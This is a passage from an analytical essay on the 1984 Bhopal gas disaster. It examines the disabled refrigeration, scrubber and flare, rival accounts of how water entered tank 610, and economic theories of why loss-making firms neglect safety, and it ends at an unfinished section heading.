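Without continuous cooling, the MIC was normally above the alarm's 11°C setting. The alarm would have sounded all the time, so the staff disconnected it, and nobody reset it to a higher temperature. *Learning from Bhopal* places the disconnection after the shutdown of January 1982, while UCC's timetable places it after the shutdown of June 1984.

Resetting the alarm would have solved only part of the problem. The temperature gauge in the control room went up only to 25°C, and a technical assessment that CounterPunch quotes put storage temperatures at 15 to 40°C over the year. For part of the year, the staff could not have known how hot the MIC was. UCC's investigators gave a lower range of 15 to 20°C for June to December. If they were right, an alarm set a few degrees above 20°C could have worked on the night of the leak, and resetting it would have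 taken little more than a technician's time.

That assumes the instrument worked, which is in doubt. Ayres and Rohatgi report a reading above 20°C at 11 p.m. and one off the top of the scale by 12:40 a.m. But the scientists who investigated for the Indian government found that the tank's temperature sensor and its connections had been out of order for quite some time, and that the staff were not recording temperatures.

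In March 1985, Jackson Browning, UCC's vice-president for health, safety and environment, said that if water got into a tank in West Virginia, the alarm would alert the operators within an hour. They could then turn the refrigeration up fully and prepare to get rid of the MIC. The operators at Bhopal had to rely on a pressure gauge and the stinging in their eyes.

### The vent gas scrubber

The scrubber was in use until the plant stopped making MIC on 22 or 23 October 1984, depending on the source. UCC's investigators reported that it was put on standby on 23 October. In normal operation, a pump circulated caustic soda through the tower, and a second pump started automatically if the flow dropped. On standby, nothing circulated until somebody started a pump by hand. The pressure controls on the MIC tanks could vent gas into the scrubber but could not turn on its pumps.

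The scrubber then underwent maintenance, which began on 31 October according to a plant maintenance card that Venu Gopal produced in court. The judgment gives the completion date as 25 December in one paragraph and 25 November in another. November is more likely, because 25 December was three weeks after the disaster. Rajeev Kapoor, a chemical engineer at the plant, testified that the scrubber was in working condition on 2 December but shut down, which agrees with UCC's description of it as on standby. The Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal found that the scrubber was not operational and that the managers were negligent, but did not establish who had ordered it shut down. CounterPunch blames Mukund, who as plant manager was clearly responsible even if someone else gave the order.

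The scrubber was probably left idle because its everyday work was to clean waste gases from the production unit, and there were no longer any to clean. Leaving it idle saved some caustic soda and the electricity for one pump. None of the main accounts gives a figure for the saving, but it can't have been much.

The staff were supposed to measure the strength of the scrubber's caustic soda every day and top it up when necessary. UCC's investigation found that the scrubber had gone without regular maintenance while on standby, and Ayres and Rohatgi mention an allegation that its supply of caustic soda was low. The scrubber was the easiest of the three systems to restore, because someone had to check the solution, switch on a pump and leave it on while the tanks held MIC. UCC kept the equivalent scrubber in West Virginia running.

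### The flare tower

The flare was out of action for two reasons. According to a source that CounterPunch quotes, the staff routinely put out its pilot flame whenever the plant was not operating, even with large amounts of MIC in storage. Relighting the pilot would not have been enough in December, because the staff had removed a corroded length of the pipe leading to the flare and had not replaced it.

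UCC's investigators could not establish when maintenance on the flare began. A maintenance card in the court's evidence covers work on the flare's vent pipe from 25 November to 3 December. CounterPunch's source says the flare had been out of service for a month, in breach of Indian air pollution rules. Both accounts can be true if the flare was already out of use when the staff opened the card. CounterPunch again holds Mukund responsible, but neither UCC's timetable nor the court's findings on the flare identify who took it out of service.

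ICMR's teaching case says that Mukund had the flame put out to save coal. Coal is an unlikely fuel for a pilot flame, which is another reason to be cautious about that account. Putting out the pilot must have saved some fuel, but removing the pipe saved nothing unless UCIL also avoided buying a new one. To restore the flare, UCIL needed a length of pipe, a crew to fit it and a lit pilot. It could have had the new piece ready before removing the old one, or waited to start the job until the MIC was gone.

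### Savings, neglected repairs and a mistaken belief

"Cost-cutting" therefore covers three things at Bhopal. One is a direct saving, where managers turn off working equipment because it costs money to run. The evidence for this is strongest for the refrigeration system, but incomplete even there. The plant first switched the system to occasional use because of a dangerous leak, and saving money probably became an important motive only in 1984.

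Neglected repairs did more damage. *Learning from Bhopal* traces a chain of faults back to the pump seals, the best example. The staff moved MIC with nitrogen instead of the unreliable pumps, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipes, so air got in and the carbon steel rusted. The rust made MIC vapour form solid deposits, which the staff flushed out with water. A plant with reliable pumps could have kept its MIC cold, left its alarm connected and had much less need to run water through pipes connected to the tanks.

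The plant's losses directly affected repairs. Kamal Krishna Parikh, a prosecution witness, told the court that the managers' economy drive included an instruction to patch corroded pipes by welding or other means instead of replacing them. Parikh was not speaking specifically about the flare, but one would expect a missing length of corroded pipe under such a policy. Neglecting a repair also leaves less of a record than deciding to switch something off, since nobody has to sign an order to neglect it.

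The third reason was a belief that a unit no longer needed protection once it had stopped producing. This explains why the scrubber was idle better than cost-cutting does, and also why the flare was routinely put out. Macleod concludes that the local managers underestimated the risk of the stored chemicals once MIC production had ended. Loss Prevention Bulletin makes the same criticism in its summary of UCC's report. On the night of the leak, Mukund reportedly told the police that the gas could not be coming from his plant because it was shut down.

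A profitable factory could make this mistake too, for example during a seasonal stoppage. At Bhopal, the losses created the occasion for it by leading UCIL to wind the plant down while its tanks still held MIC. According to UCIL, when production stopped on 22 October, tank 610 held 41 tonnes, tank 611 held 43 and the spare tank about one. Stopping production kept that stock from growing but did not make it safer. The tanks could still vent, and their relief valves still led to the scrubber and the flare.

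In some ways the stored MIC was more dangerous than before. It stayed in tank 610 for six weeks, and CounterPunch notes that there is no record of anyone analysing it after 19 October. The plant was also not really idle, since the Sevin unit restarted on 24 November and ran until the day of the leak. An operator, Ajay Pradhan, testified that he supplied the unit with MIC while the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of action.

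The plant also had too much MIC to use up quickly. According to the judgment, it made three to four tonnes of Sevin a day, which would have used about one tonne of MIC a day. At that rate the two main tanks held about twelve weeks' supply. The drop in tank 611's contents between 24 November and 2 December suggests that the Sevin unit could run more than twice as fast, but even then it would have taken about five weeks to use the stock. The managers could have kept the scrubber and flare ready for that long, or made less MIC in October. After the disaster, about 21 tonnes remained in tank 611, and by 22 December the plant had turned all of it into carbaryl (Sevin).

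## How much of the disaster cost-cutting explains

The reaction in tank 610 started after something, almost certainly water, got into the tank. Idle safety equipment could not have started it, and whether the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were working mattered only after that. Cost-cutting may have contributed more to the water getting in or more to the gas getting out, so it makes sense to examine the two separately.

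### How the water got in

Investigators had poor evidence from the start. India's Central Bureau of Investigation took control of the site straight after the leak. UCC's team saw only some of the plant's records and could not question the workers who had been there, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024). The Madhya Pradesh government asked a judge, N. K. Singh, to hold an inquiry, but ended it in December 1985 and never published findings. An Indian magazine reported that government lawyers feared a finding of shared blame would reduce the compensation from UCC.

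The official Indian explanation, set out by government scientists in Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues' *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas Leakage* (1985), is that the water came from the pipe washing on the evening of 2 December. Macleod describes water backing up from the filters into a shared vent pipe, rising 7 metres and travelling about 150 metres to tank 610. Several things had to go wrong at once for it to get that far. Ayres and Rohatgi list a faulty isolation valve, blocked bleeder valves that should have drained the water away, and an open "jumper" connecting two vent lines.

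*Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* (Weisman, 1985) reported that Choudhary, the production manager, doubted the water had enough pressure to get through so much pipe. Macleod adds that there were closed valves in the way, and that investigators found no water when they drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point two months later. But many of the plant's valves leaked, and the heat of the reaction could have dried out the pipe. Raising water 7 metres takes only about 10 psi, so the height alone is not much of an obstacle. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin's 1985 summary, UCC's own investigators noted that tank 610 had been unable to hold nitrogen pressure, and thought the water had probably come in the same way the nitrogen was getting out.

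The staff cuts only partly explain the missing slip blind. UCC's auditors had found workers cleaning filters without slip blinds in May 1982, a year before the main cuts. Workers also had a safety reason to leave them out, because fitting or removing one meant opening pipes with leaking valves. Mohammed Ashraf Khan had died in December 1981 after doing that. The cuts made the bad habit harder to correct, because by December 1984 the night shift had no maintenance crew to fit a slip blind even if someone had asked for one.

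The speed of events counts against another theory, that water and other contaminants seeped into tank 610 over the six weeks it stood without nitrogen pressure. Fabiano, Seay and colleagues (2016), in *A Study on the Determining Role of Timely Emergency Management*, calculate that water reacted almost as soon as it entered the tank. Half a tonne arriving over six weeks would have warmed the MIC slightly each day, but it would not have taken the tank from 2 psi to bursting point in two hours. The 1982 auditors had warned that material from the scrubber could contaminate a tank, and slow contamination may still have left iron in the tank that made the later reaction worse.

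UCC came to believe that someone had put the water in on purpose. In March 1985 it still said that 120 to 240 gallons had entered "inadvertently or deliberately", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. UCC then hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, whose investigator Ashok Kalelkar told a London conference in May 1988 that it was a "virtual certainty" that someone had connected a hose directly to the tank. In this account, a disgruntled worker removed a pressure gauge and attached the hose in its place, meaning only to spoil a batch of MIC. The evidence was a missing gauge, a hose left running, signs of altered log sheets and a commotion during the tea break.

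Everyone on shift that night disputed the sabotage theory. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* points out that Kalelkar, whom UCC presented as independent, had been on the company's own investigation team. Even Mukund, the plant manager, who favoured the theory, told Weisman there was "no direct evidence" for it. In a press release, the Indian scientists called the theory "obviously an afterthought", according to a news report that Sikh Heritage Education reprinted. A finding of sabotage could also have reduced UCC's liability. Frightened staff may have altered the logs only to hide a mistake. The gauge and hose are better evidence, but they suggest only that someone connected a hose, not that the person meant harm.

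One innocent explanation is that a worker trying to pressurise tank 610 with nitrogen connected a water hose by mistake. Investigators found chloroform in the Sevin unit's feed tank, which suggests that someone had moved at least some material out of tank 610. Mukund thought a mix-up impossible because the pipes had different colours, labels and sizes. Macleod replies that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars, despite similar precautions.

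### Bloch's account of the final production run

Bloch argues that the worker who connected the hose was following instructions. In Bloch's account, MIC production had stopped earlier in 1984 after the money for maintenance ran out, leaving a large stock of raw materials. Instead of writing the materials off, UCIL decided to turn them into pesticide before its operating licence was due to expire on 1 January 1985. The MIC unit started up again on 7 October, with workers from UCIL's battery factory and a single working circulation pump for two tanks. The company planned to keep it running until the raw materials ran out or both tanks were full.

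The pump failed on 19 October, but the run continued. Without the pump, the staff could not sample the MIC, so nobody noticed that it contained too much chloroform. Solid deposits had clogged the vent line and disrupted the distillation column. The deposits had also stopped tank 610's vent valve from closing, so the tank could not hold pressure and the staff could not empty it.

On 2 December, with 29 days left, a supervisor gave a temporary operator a hand-drawn diagram showing how to flush the vent valve with water. The operator closed another valve to protect the tank, unscrewed a pressure gauge and attached a hose. But deposits had kept that valve from closing fully too, and the water dissolved them and ran into the tank.

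Bloch's theory explains the missing gauge and the hose without a saboteur, and why someone was working on tank 610 that night. Its main weakness is that many workers testified that the water came from the filter washing, some 60 metres away. Bloch also says that tank 611 was almost empty by then, but it still held about 21 tonnes. That makes emptying tank 610 less urgent, though UCIL was still short of time. To use up the 62 tonnes in both tanks by the end of the year, the Sevin unit would have had to consume more than two tonnes a day. Macleod finds the theory convincing but accepts that the water's exact route may never be known.

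Money-saving decisions contributed to the disaster in every account except sabotage, but many of them were made before the plant began losing money. UCC's design standard required stainless steel for equipment that handled MIC. Bloch and Vaughen explain that UCIL used carbon steel for the tanks' vent pipes and valves to reduce construction costs, relying on a constant flow of nitrogen to keep out the air that would rust them. That protection ended soon after the unit opened, when staff began using the nitrogen to move MIC, and washing the pipes with water became routine.

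| Account | Contribution of economies during the losses | Contribution of earlier economies |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe washing | No maintenance crew at night; unrepaired valves | Carbon-steel vent pipes |
| Gradual contamination | Idle scrubber; tank left without nitrogen pressure | Carbon-steel vent pipes |
| Sabotage | Possibly resentment over job cuts | None |
| Hose mix-up | Inexperienced workers | Nitrogen used instead of better pumps |
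| Bloch's account | Final run to use up raw materials; borrowed workers | Carbon-steel vent pipes; nitrogen used instead of better pumps |

The disaster most likely began with an accident during washing, whether the hose was at the filters or at the tank. Staff at a profitable plant would also have washed the pipes, though they would probably have been more experienced and less rushed.

### What a working scrubber could have done

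Tank 610 held about 41 tonnes of MIC, and 12.5 tonnes of residue stayed behind, so probably 28 to 30 tonnes escaped, rather than the 40 tonnes often quoted. The safety valve is thought to have been open for two hours, which gives an average rate of about 15 tonnes an hour. If nearly all of the gas escaped in 45 to 60 minutes, as it did according to some accounts, the rate was 30 to 40 tonnes an hour.

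Ayres and Rohatgi give two capacities for the scrubber that differ by a factor of more than 90: eight tonnes of MIC an hour at full capacity, and a rating of 86 kilograms an hour at 35°C and 15 psi. They took the figures from different Indian magazines and do not reconcile them. The most likely explanation is that 86 kilograms was the routine flow of vapour the tower had to clean, while eight tonnes was the most its caustic soda could neutralise with everything running at full strength. Neither figure applies to very hot gas arriving at several times the rated pressure.

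A scrubber in perfect condition, working at eight tonnes an hour, could have neutralised about 16 of the 30 tonnes in two hours, or 6 to 8 tonnes if the release took less than an hour. At the lower rating, it would have neutralised about 170 kilograms in two hours. It might also have run out of caustic soda, since neutralising a tonne of MIC can take up to 1.4 tonnes of it. Ayres and Rohatgi add that the heat of neutralisation would have raised the pressure further and forced much of the MIC out through the overflow. According to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development, the tower held little caustic soda that night, and it treated only a small part of the gas before running out.

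A working scrubber might therefore have reduced the release by between a fifth and a half, and possibly by much less. Fabiano and colleagues conclude that the safety equipment failed because it was unavailable, not because it was too small, but their introduction describes some of it as undersized, which is more accurate for the scrubber.

### What refrigeration could have done

The refrigeration unit had a rating of 30 tons. If these are refrigeration tons, a measure of cooling power equal to about 3.5 kilowatts each, it could remove heat at about 105 kilowatts. One tonne of water reacting with MIC at 3,700 BTU per pound gives off about 8.6 billion joules:

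8.6 × 10⁹ J ÷ 105,000 W ≈ 82,000 seconds ≈ 23 hours

The reaction ran out of control less than three hours after the order to wash the pipes. In that time, the refrigeration unit could have removed about an eighth of the heat. That estimate uses the figure of 3,700 BTU, which includes some of the reactions that follow the first one. Fabiano and colleagues count only the first reaction, which gives about a quarter as much heat, but the unit would still have needed six hours to remove it. In their model, the tank was producing about 650 kilowatts by 11 p.m. By 12:30 a.m., trimerisation alone was producing 12 megawatts, more than a hundred times what the unit could remove.

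Refrigeration could still have given more time by cooling the MIC before any water arrived. In the same model, the tank warms from 15°C to 32°C in the first hour. If it had started 10 to 15 degrees colder, it would have taken another 35 to 50 minutes to reach 32°C at that rate, and longer in practice because the reactions are slower in the cold. With refrigeration running, the temperature alarm would also have been connected.

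It is uncertain how much cooling would have slowed the reaction. Ayres and Rohatgi's figure of up to 200 times comes from a private communication, not a published experiment. UCC's data, which Fabiano and colleagues cite, suggest a smaller effect. Without a catalyst, MIC took 67 hours to run away at 6°C and 23 hours at 20°C. If that trend holds, MIC would take about seven times as long to run away at 0°C as at 25°C. With iron chloride added, it took only about an hour. Iron in the tank could therefore have cancelled out most of the benefit of cooling.

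*Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (Ball, 2010) gives more reason to think that cooling could have prevented the runaway altogether. Ball modelled the liquid around the water inlet as a small, well-stirred reactor, with the rest of the MIC as its coolant. When the surroundings are at about 13°C, the reactor's temperature stays steady. When they are above about 17°C, the reactor's temperature becomes unstable and swings violently, and when they reach 19°C, it quickly rises past MIC's boiling point. A standard comparison of heat produced with heat lost does not capture this instability, and predicts that the liquid would settle safely at about 32°C.

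UCC estimated that the stored MIC was at 15 to 20°C, a range that spans Ball's threshold. If the model is right, keeping the tank near 0°C might have prevented the disaster and left only a contaminated batch. But Ball had to estimate some inputs, and Fabiano and colleagues doubt that the water could have caused a runaway at such a low temperature. Ayres and Rohatgi thought the MIC would have escaped anyway, only somewhat later.

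The extra time would have helped only if someone had used it. Fabiano and colleagues calculate that stopping the water by about 10:45 p.m. could have prevented the runaway. Palazzi, Curro' and Fabiano (2015), in *A critical approach to safety equipment and emergency time evaluation*, argue that acting when the tank reached 10 psi, the reading at 11 p.m., would "surely" have mitigated the disaster even with the protective equipment out of use. That claim seems too confident. The 2016 calculation includes releasing gas at a controlled rate through the existing vent, and it treats 20 parts per million at ground level as the danger limit, while the current American limit is 0.12.

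The operators would have had a better chance of acting in time with an alarm and a cold tank, or with a larger and more experienced crew. In this way, the staff cuts and the idle refrigeration made each other's effects worse.

### Whether the flare would have exploded

Ayres and Rohatgi write that it was "just as well" that nobody could light the flare, because lighting it would have caused a violent explosion. They took this claim from a magazine article and give no calculation. The claim is plausible for that night, when lighting a flame near an open pipe full of flammable gas would have been extremely dangerous. It is less convincing for a flare that was already lit and properly connected, because the flare had a seal tank at its base to stop flames from travelling back down the pipe, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's 1985 summary.

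However, the flare was mainly meant to burn waste gas from the carbon monoxide unit and vapour from the methylamine vaporiser's safety valve. It was not designed for 15 tonnes of MIC an hour. Macleod thought in 2014 that a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm, but wrote in 2024 that we will never know whether it would have coped. The scrubber would probably have let through at least half of the gas, so how much harm working safety equipment would have prevented depends heavily on the flare.

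### Causes older than the losses

UCIL could store 41 tonnes of MIC in one place because UCC had insisted on large tanks. The Indian scientists blamed the "needless storage of large quantities", along with poor materials, instruments and alarms. A 200-litre drum of the kind UCIL had once imported holds about 190 kilograms, so tank 610 held as much MIC as 210 drums. A reaction in one drum might have killed workers, but it would not have poisoned a city. Ayres and Rohatgi also criticise the concrete around the tanks, which prevented staff from cooling them with water from outside. They note that Bayer's plants in Germany could divert a large leak into an area that could be flooded with water.

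The safeguards were also less independent than they looked. Bloch's *Rethinking Bhopal* applies layer of protection analysis, which engineers introduced in 2001. The method counts a safeguard as reducing the chance of an accident only if it can work when the others fail. At Bhopal, the refrigeration, the temperature alarm and the route to the spare tank all depended on the circulation pump, and the seals on the plant's MIC pumps leaked about every 24 days. Bloch estimates that cooling water leaking into the tanks would cause one uncontrolled release in ten years. Companies that use the method might accept one in ten million years for a release that could harm a whole community. The analysis benefits from hindsight, but it describes the plant as UCIL built it, before any of the cuts.

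The factory was also close to the old town, the railway station and the bus station. In 1979 the city extended its boundary to take in the site. The state had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and only two of the inspectors were in Bhopal. Each had to visit more than 400 factories a year by public transport, and they regarded UCIL's plant as a model of safety.

Telling the public what to do would probably have saved more lives than anything else, and would have cost very little. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that a van with a loudspeaker, telling people to breathe through wet cloths, would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives. They also report that Varadarajan, who led the Indian scientists, thought staying indoors with a wet cloth would have saved almost everyone. That is probably too optimistic for people living beside the plant's fence. But UCIL had never had a public warning plan,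 so it had not cut one to save money. It lacked one partly because of secrecy and partly because nobody had planned for a release on this scale.

### Whether UCC controlled the plant

In a statement on the disaster's twentieth anniversary, Union Carbide (2004) said that UCIL, an Indian company, had designed, built and managed the Bhopal plant with Indian consultants and workers, and that only sabotage could have caused the leak. Dow Chemical, which bought UCC in 2001, also stresses that UCIL owned and operated the plant.

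There is some evidence for this. The Indian subsidiary of a London engineering firm, Humphreys and Glasgow, did the detailed design. UCC's representatives on UCIL's board were not technical experts, and all but one worked in Hong Kong. UCIL departed from UCC's own standard by using carbon-steel pipes.

But the detailed design followed a "design package" from UCC. UCC had also overruled UCIL on the size of the tanks. It owned most of UCIL's shares and could veto its decisions. Some unnamed Bhopal staff said that UCC had approved shutting off the refrigeration, which UCC denied. Ayres and Rohatgi, who are generally sympathetic to UCC, thought it "virtually certain" that UCC had pressed UCIL to reduce the plant's losses, though not that UCC had specified how.

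UCC's case is therefore reasonably strong on daily operations but weak on the original design and the budget. A parent company can be responsible for a budget that makes skipped repairs likely, even if it doesn't choose which repairs to skip.

### What the cuts changed

The cuts did not create the hazard. The large tanks, rusting pipes, shared pump, crowded neighbourhood and uninformed public would have been there even if Sevin had sold well. The plant was already washing MIC pipes with water before the losses began, and a profitable plant could also have had a serious release.

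But the cuts made a disaster considerably more likely. They removed experienced people and the night maintenance crew, and left valves and instruments unrepaired. If Bloch is right, an attempt to recover some money from leftover raw materials also filled the tanks and then led to the fatal flushing. With the original crew, cold MIC and a working alarm, there is a fair chance that someone would have stopped the water in time.

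Once the reaction had run out of control, the safeguards lost to the cuts would have helped less than people often assume. A working scrubber might have halved the release at best, and the flare might have burned much of the rest or failed under the load. Even half the gas could have killed a great many people. The number of deaths depended more on how much MIC UCIL stored, how close people lived and what they knew, and the plant's financial losses explain very little about those factors.

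## Why a firm that is losing money cuts protection

Idling the refrigeration saved UCIL about $13,750 a year, and the cuts to the MIC crews saved perhaps $65,000 to $165,000. The leak later cost its parent company $470 million. Researchers have several explanations for why a firm that is losing money might take such a large risk for such small savings. Economists have mostly looked at owners who weigh a risk and take it because other people would bear most of the harm. Engineers and management researchers have described how protection can decay without anyone weighing the risk, an explanation that fits Bhopal better.

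### Drift toward the limit of safe operation

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described people as working within three limits, beyond which the firm fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Within these limits, people keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push them toward cheaper methods, and they prefer easier ones. Both pressures move the work toward the limit of safety.

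Rasmussen was writing about competitive industries in general. Managers of a plant that is losing money have more reason to cut costs, because the plant is already close to financial failure. If they cut staff, the remaining workers also come closer to being overloaded.

Backup systems make the drift hard to notice. In a plant with several layers of protection, breaching one of them has "no immediate, visible effect". Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on shortcuts other people have taken, possibly in another department and years earlier. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew each made decisions that looked economical within their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

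Rasmussen named Bhopal as another case of this drift, and much of the evidence fits. Omitting the slip blinds, using nitrogen instead of pumps and disconnecting the alarm each got around a local difficulty, and each was tolerable only if the other layers of protection worked. Rasmussen also thought that if one trigger had not set off such an accident, another very likely would have later. If he was right, the long dispute about how water got into tank 610 matters less for prevention than for deciding who was to blame.

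Rasmussen's reliance on court reports of disasters weakens the theory. Investigators nearly always find shortcuts when they look back from a disaster, but nobody holds an inquiry into a plant that took the same shortcuts and had no accident. Drift also can't explain the size of Bhopal's tanks, because UCC chose that size at the start.

### Savings that show and accidents that don't

A cut in spending shows up in a firm's next accounts, but an accident that didn't happen isn't recorded anywhere. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a complaint an engineer at a car company made to them.

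The danger of removing a safeguard is hardest to see when disasters are rare. If removing one raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 2%, the chance of getting through five years without a disaster falls only from 99% to 90%. A manager who removes the safeguard will probably see five years without a disaster and may well conclude that the plant never needed it. The staff at Bhopal left the MIC uncooled most of the time for almost three years, and the defence at the criminal trial used those years as evidence that the plant could run safely without cooling.

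Managers of profitable firms can make the same mistake, but losses make it more likely because managers then look for savings. Once they have made the obvious cuts, equipment that seems to do nothing is a natural place to look next.

### How skipped maintenance breeds breakdowns

Repenning and Sterman studied more than a dozen improvement programmes in industries from semiconductors to oil. In their model, a plant's output depends on the hours people work and on the condition of its equipment and procedures, which they call capability. Capability declines through wear unless maintenance and training restore it. A manager can raise output at once by moving hours from maintenance to production, because capability takes time to fall. They call this delay a "grace period".

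After that, machines begin to break down more often. Mechanics have to leave their planned work for emergency repairs, which leads to more breakdowns. To escape this "capability trap", a firm must pay for planned maintenance and take working machines out of service months before it sees any benefit. Those months are especially hard for a firm that is short of money.

The American chemical company Du Pont fell into the trap after cutting costs in the 1970s. By 1991 it was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in the industry, yet its plants were running 10 to 15% less of the time. Some plants then adopted a planned maintenance programme. By the end of 1993 their direct maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants outside the programme had risen by 7%. The difference is large, although plants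 that adopt such a programme early may be better managed to begin with.

Repenning and Sterman recommend improvements such as a more durable pump seal, which fails less often and frees mechanics for other work. The staff at Bhopal worked around the failing seals instead, and these workarounds caused new faults elsewhere in the plant.

Bhopal was also worse than the model because its breakdowns gave managers little financial reason to change course. When a production machine breaks down, the firm loses output, and its managers eventually have to respond. But UCIL lost no output when the flare was missing a pipe, and because the plant was running at a third of its capacity or less, it lost few sales even when a pump broke.

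### Owners who cannot pay for the harm

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages for an injury "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a person has less incentive to be careful. An owner with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm as though it did only $30,000, because that is the most the owner can lose.

Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the owner's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

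x + p(x)h

An owner who has to pay for any harm, has assets smaller than *h* and cares only about the average outcome will instead minimise

x + p(x)y

Because the owner's assets (*y*) are smaller than the harm an accident would cause (*h*), the owner spends too little on care. In Shavell's model, care falls as assets fall, and below a certain level of assets the owner takes no care at all. A firm that loses money year after year is using up its assets, so it has less and less to lose in court.

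For example, suppose a one-time repair costs 1 million and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.2%. The disaster would cause 1,000 million of harm, but the owner can lose at most 100 million.

Gain to society: (0.02 − 0.002) × 1,000 million = 18 million a year

Gain to the owner: (0.02 − 0.002) × 100 million = 1.8 million a year

An owner who expects to run the plant for another year will still make the repair, despite receiving only a tenth of its benefit. If the plant is going to close in six months, the owner gains only 0.9 million from a repair that costs 1 million, so the owner does not make it, and society loses protection worth 9 million. Limited assets or the approaching closure alone would not have prevented the repair, but together they do.

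The amount the owner can lose determines how long the plant must keep running for the repair to pay:

| Most the owner can lose | Owner's gain per year | Time needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 million (the full harm) | 18 million | About 3 weeks |
| 100 million | 1.8 million | Nearly 7 months |
| 50 million | 0.9 million | About 13 months |
| 10 million | 0.18 million | About 5½ years |

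These figures assume that the owner must pay for any harm, even if the plant was run carefully. In many legal systems, injurers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care (negligence). Shavell shows that this rule gives poorer owners a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care frees them from liability. If the repair counted as enough care, it would be worth 2 million a year to the owner instead of 1.8 million. Over six months, that would equal the cost of the repair.

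UCC had assets of $10 billion and the settlement took less than 5% of them, so it was not judgment proof. But the settlement was small compared with the harm. Macleod puts the payment at about 100,000 rupees for each certified death, roughly five years' average wages, and notes that it included nothing for cleaning up the site. Low damages weaken an owner's incentive to prevent accidents in the same way that low assets do.

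Even at that price, idling the refrigeration was a poor bet. Saving $13,750 a year while risking a $470 million settlement makes sense only if the refrigeration reduced the yearly chance of a disaster by less than about 1 in 34,000. MIC had already leaked several times at the plant, so it is hard to believe that anyone who had thought about the risk would have put the figure so low. There is no sign that anyone at UCC or UCIL did the calculation.

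### Debt and shortage of cash

An owner close to bankruptcy may prefer risk. Jensen and Meckling (1976) imagine an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and borrows $100 million. The entrepreneur keeps most of the gain if a risky venture succeeds, but the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

The owners of a firm in debt can gain from a risky plan even if it lowers the firm's average value. Say a firm owes 90 million and has a safe plan that will leave it worth 100 million, so the owners will keep 10 million. A risky plan has an even chance of leaving the firm worth 150 million or 20 million, an average of 85 million. The owners would get 60 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, or 30 million on average, so they prefer the risky plan.

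Little of this resembles Bhopal. Skipping repairs there offered small savings rather than a large gain, and UCIL was a sizeable company with several other businesses. The closest thing to a gamble was the final production run that Bloch describes, in which UCIL filled its tanks to avoid writing off raw materials.

A related idea, which Jensen and Meckling credit to the economist Stewart Myers, applies better to safety in general. The owners of a heavily indebted firm may refuse a worthwhile investment if most of the benefit would go to the lenders. Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* describes how this could happen with safety equipment. Shareholders pay for the equipment now, but if an accident bankrupts the firm, its lenders bear much of the cost.

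Golbe and Filer also discuss firms that would like to spend more on safety but lack the cash. Managers know more than outsiders about what an investment is worth, so borrowing costs a firm more than using its own money. Safety spending may be particularly hard for outsiders to judge, which would make it depend heavily on the firm's income. UCC could easily have covered Bhopal's costs, so the company itself did not have this problem. The plant's managers could still have been short of money because their superiors had told them to reduce costs.

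Debt can also make a firm more careful. Lenders can put pressure on wasteful managers, and managers may take extra precautions to avoid bankruptcy because it is expensive. According to Golbe and Filer, only about 10% of American firms in financial distress end up in liquidation, so shareholders often still have something to protect. They conclude that theory alone cannot determine whether debt makes workplaces more or less safe.

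### Plants that are about to close

The worked example shows why an owner might refuse a repair shortly before closing a plant. This fits Bhopal in the autumn of 1984, when nobody replaced the missing length of flare pipe and UCIL abolished the night maintenance supervisors' posts a few days before the leak. The example does not explain why the staff stopped continuous cooling in January 1982, when the plant had only just begun to lose money.

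The example also assumes that the danger ends when the plant closes. At Bhopal, the MIC unit stopped in October, but the MIC left in the tanks was still dangerous. An owner who counts only the remaining weeks of production will undervalue a repair, even by their own standards.

Workers' behaviour can change too. In *Consequences of Ignoring the Complexity of Human Behaviour for Industrial Safety*, Festag and Hartwig (2016) followed a German chemical site with more than 300 employees after its owner announced in October 2006 that it would close. Accidents first fell compared with a year earlier, then rose above their usual level. Festag and Hartwig think the employees at first hoped that good results would delay the closure, and later became resigned and frustrated. There were assaults, damage to property and breakdowns that may have been sabotage. By the end, so many people were absent that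 the company had to stop production early.

This is weaker evidence of declining safety than it sounds. The site had 88 accidents during the closure phase and 92 in the comparison period, and the calendar days for which injured employees were unfit for work fell from 653 to 418, although the workforce was also shrinking. Most of the accidents were everyday injuries, some of them on the way to work, so they are a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of large releases and explosions.

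Safety improved at BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, despite the threat of closure. The refinery had fallen into the capability trap after cutting costs in the 1980s. In 1994 its staff adopted the planned maintenance methods developed at Du Pont, and for the first six months maintenance costs rose by 30%. In 1996 BP put the refinery up for sale, then announced that it would close it. Some employees left, but the rest kept the programme going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. In 1998 another company agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million.

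The staff at Lima and, in the first months, the German workers believed they could still save their jobs. At Bhopal, many of the skilled people had already left, and UCIL planned to ship the key production units abroad.

### Reputation, insurers and wealthy parents

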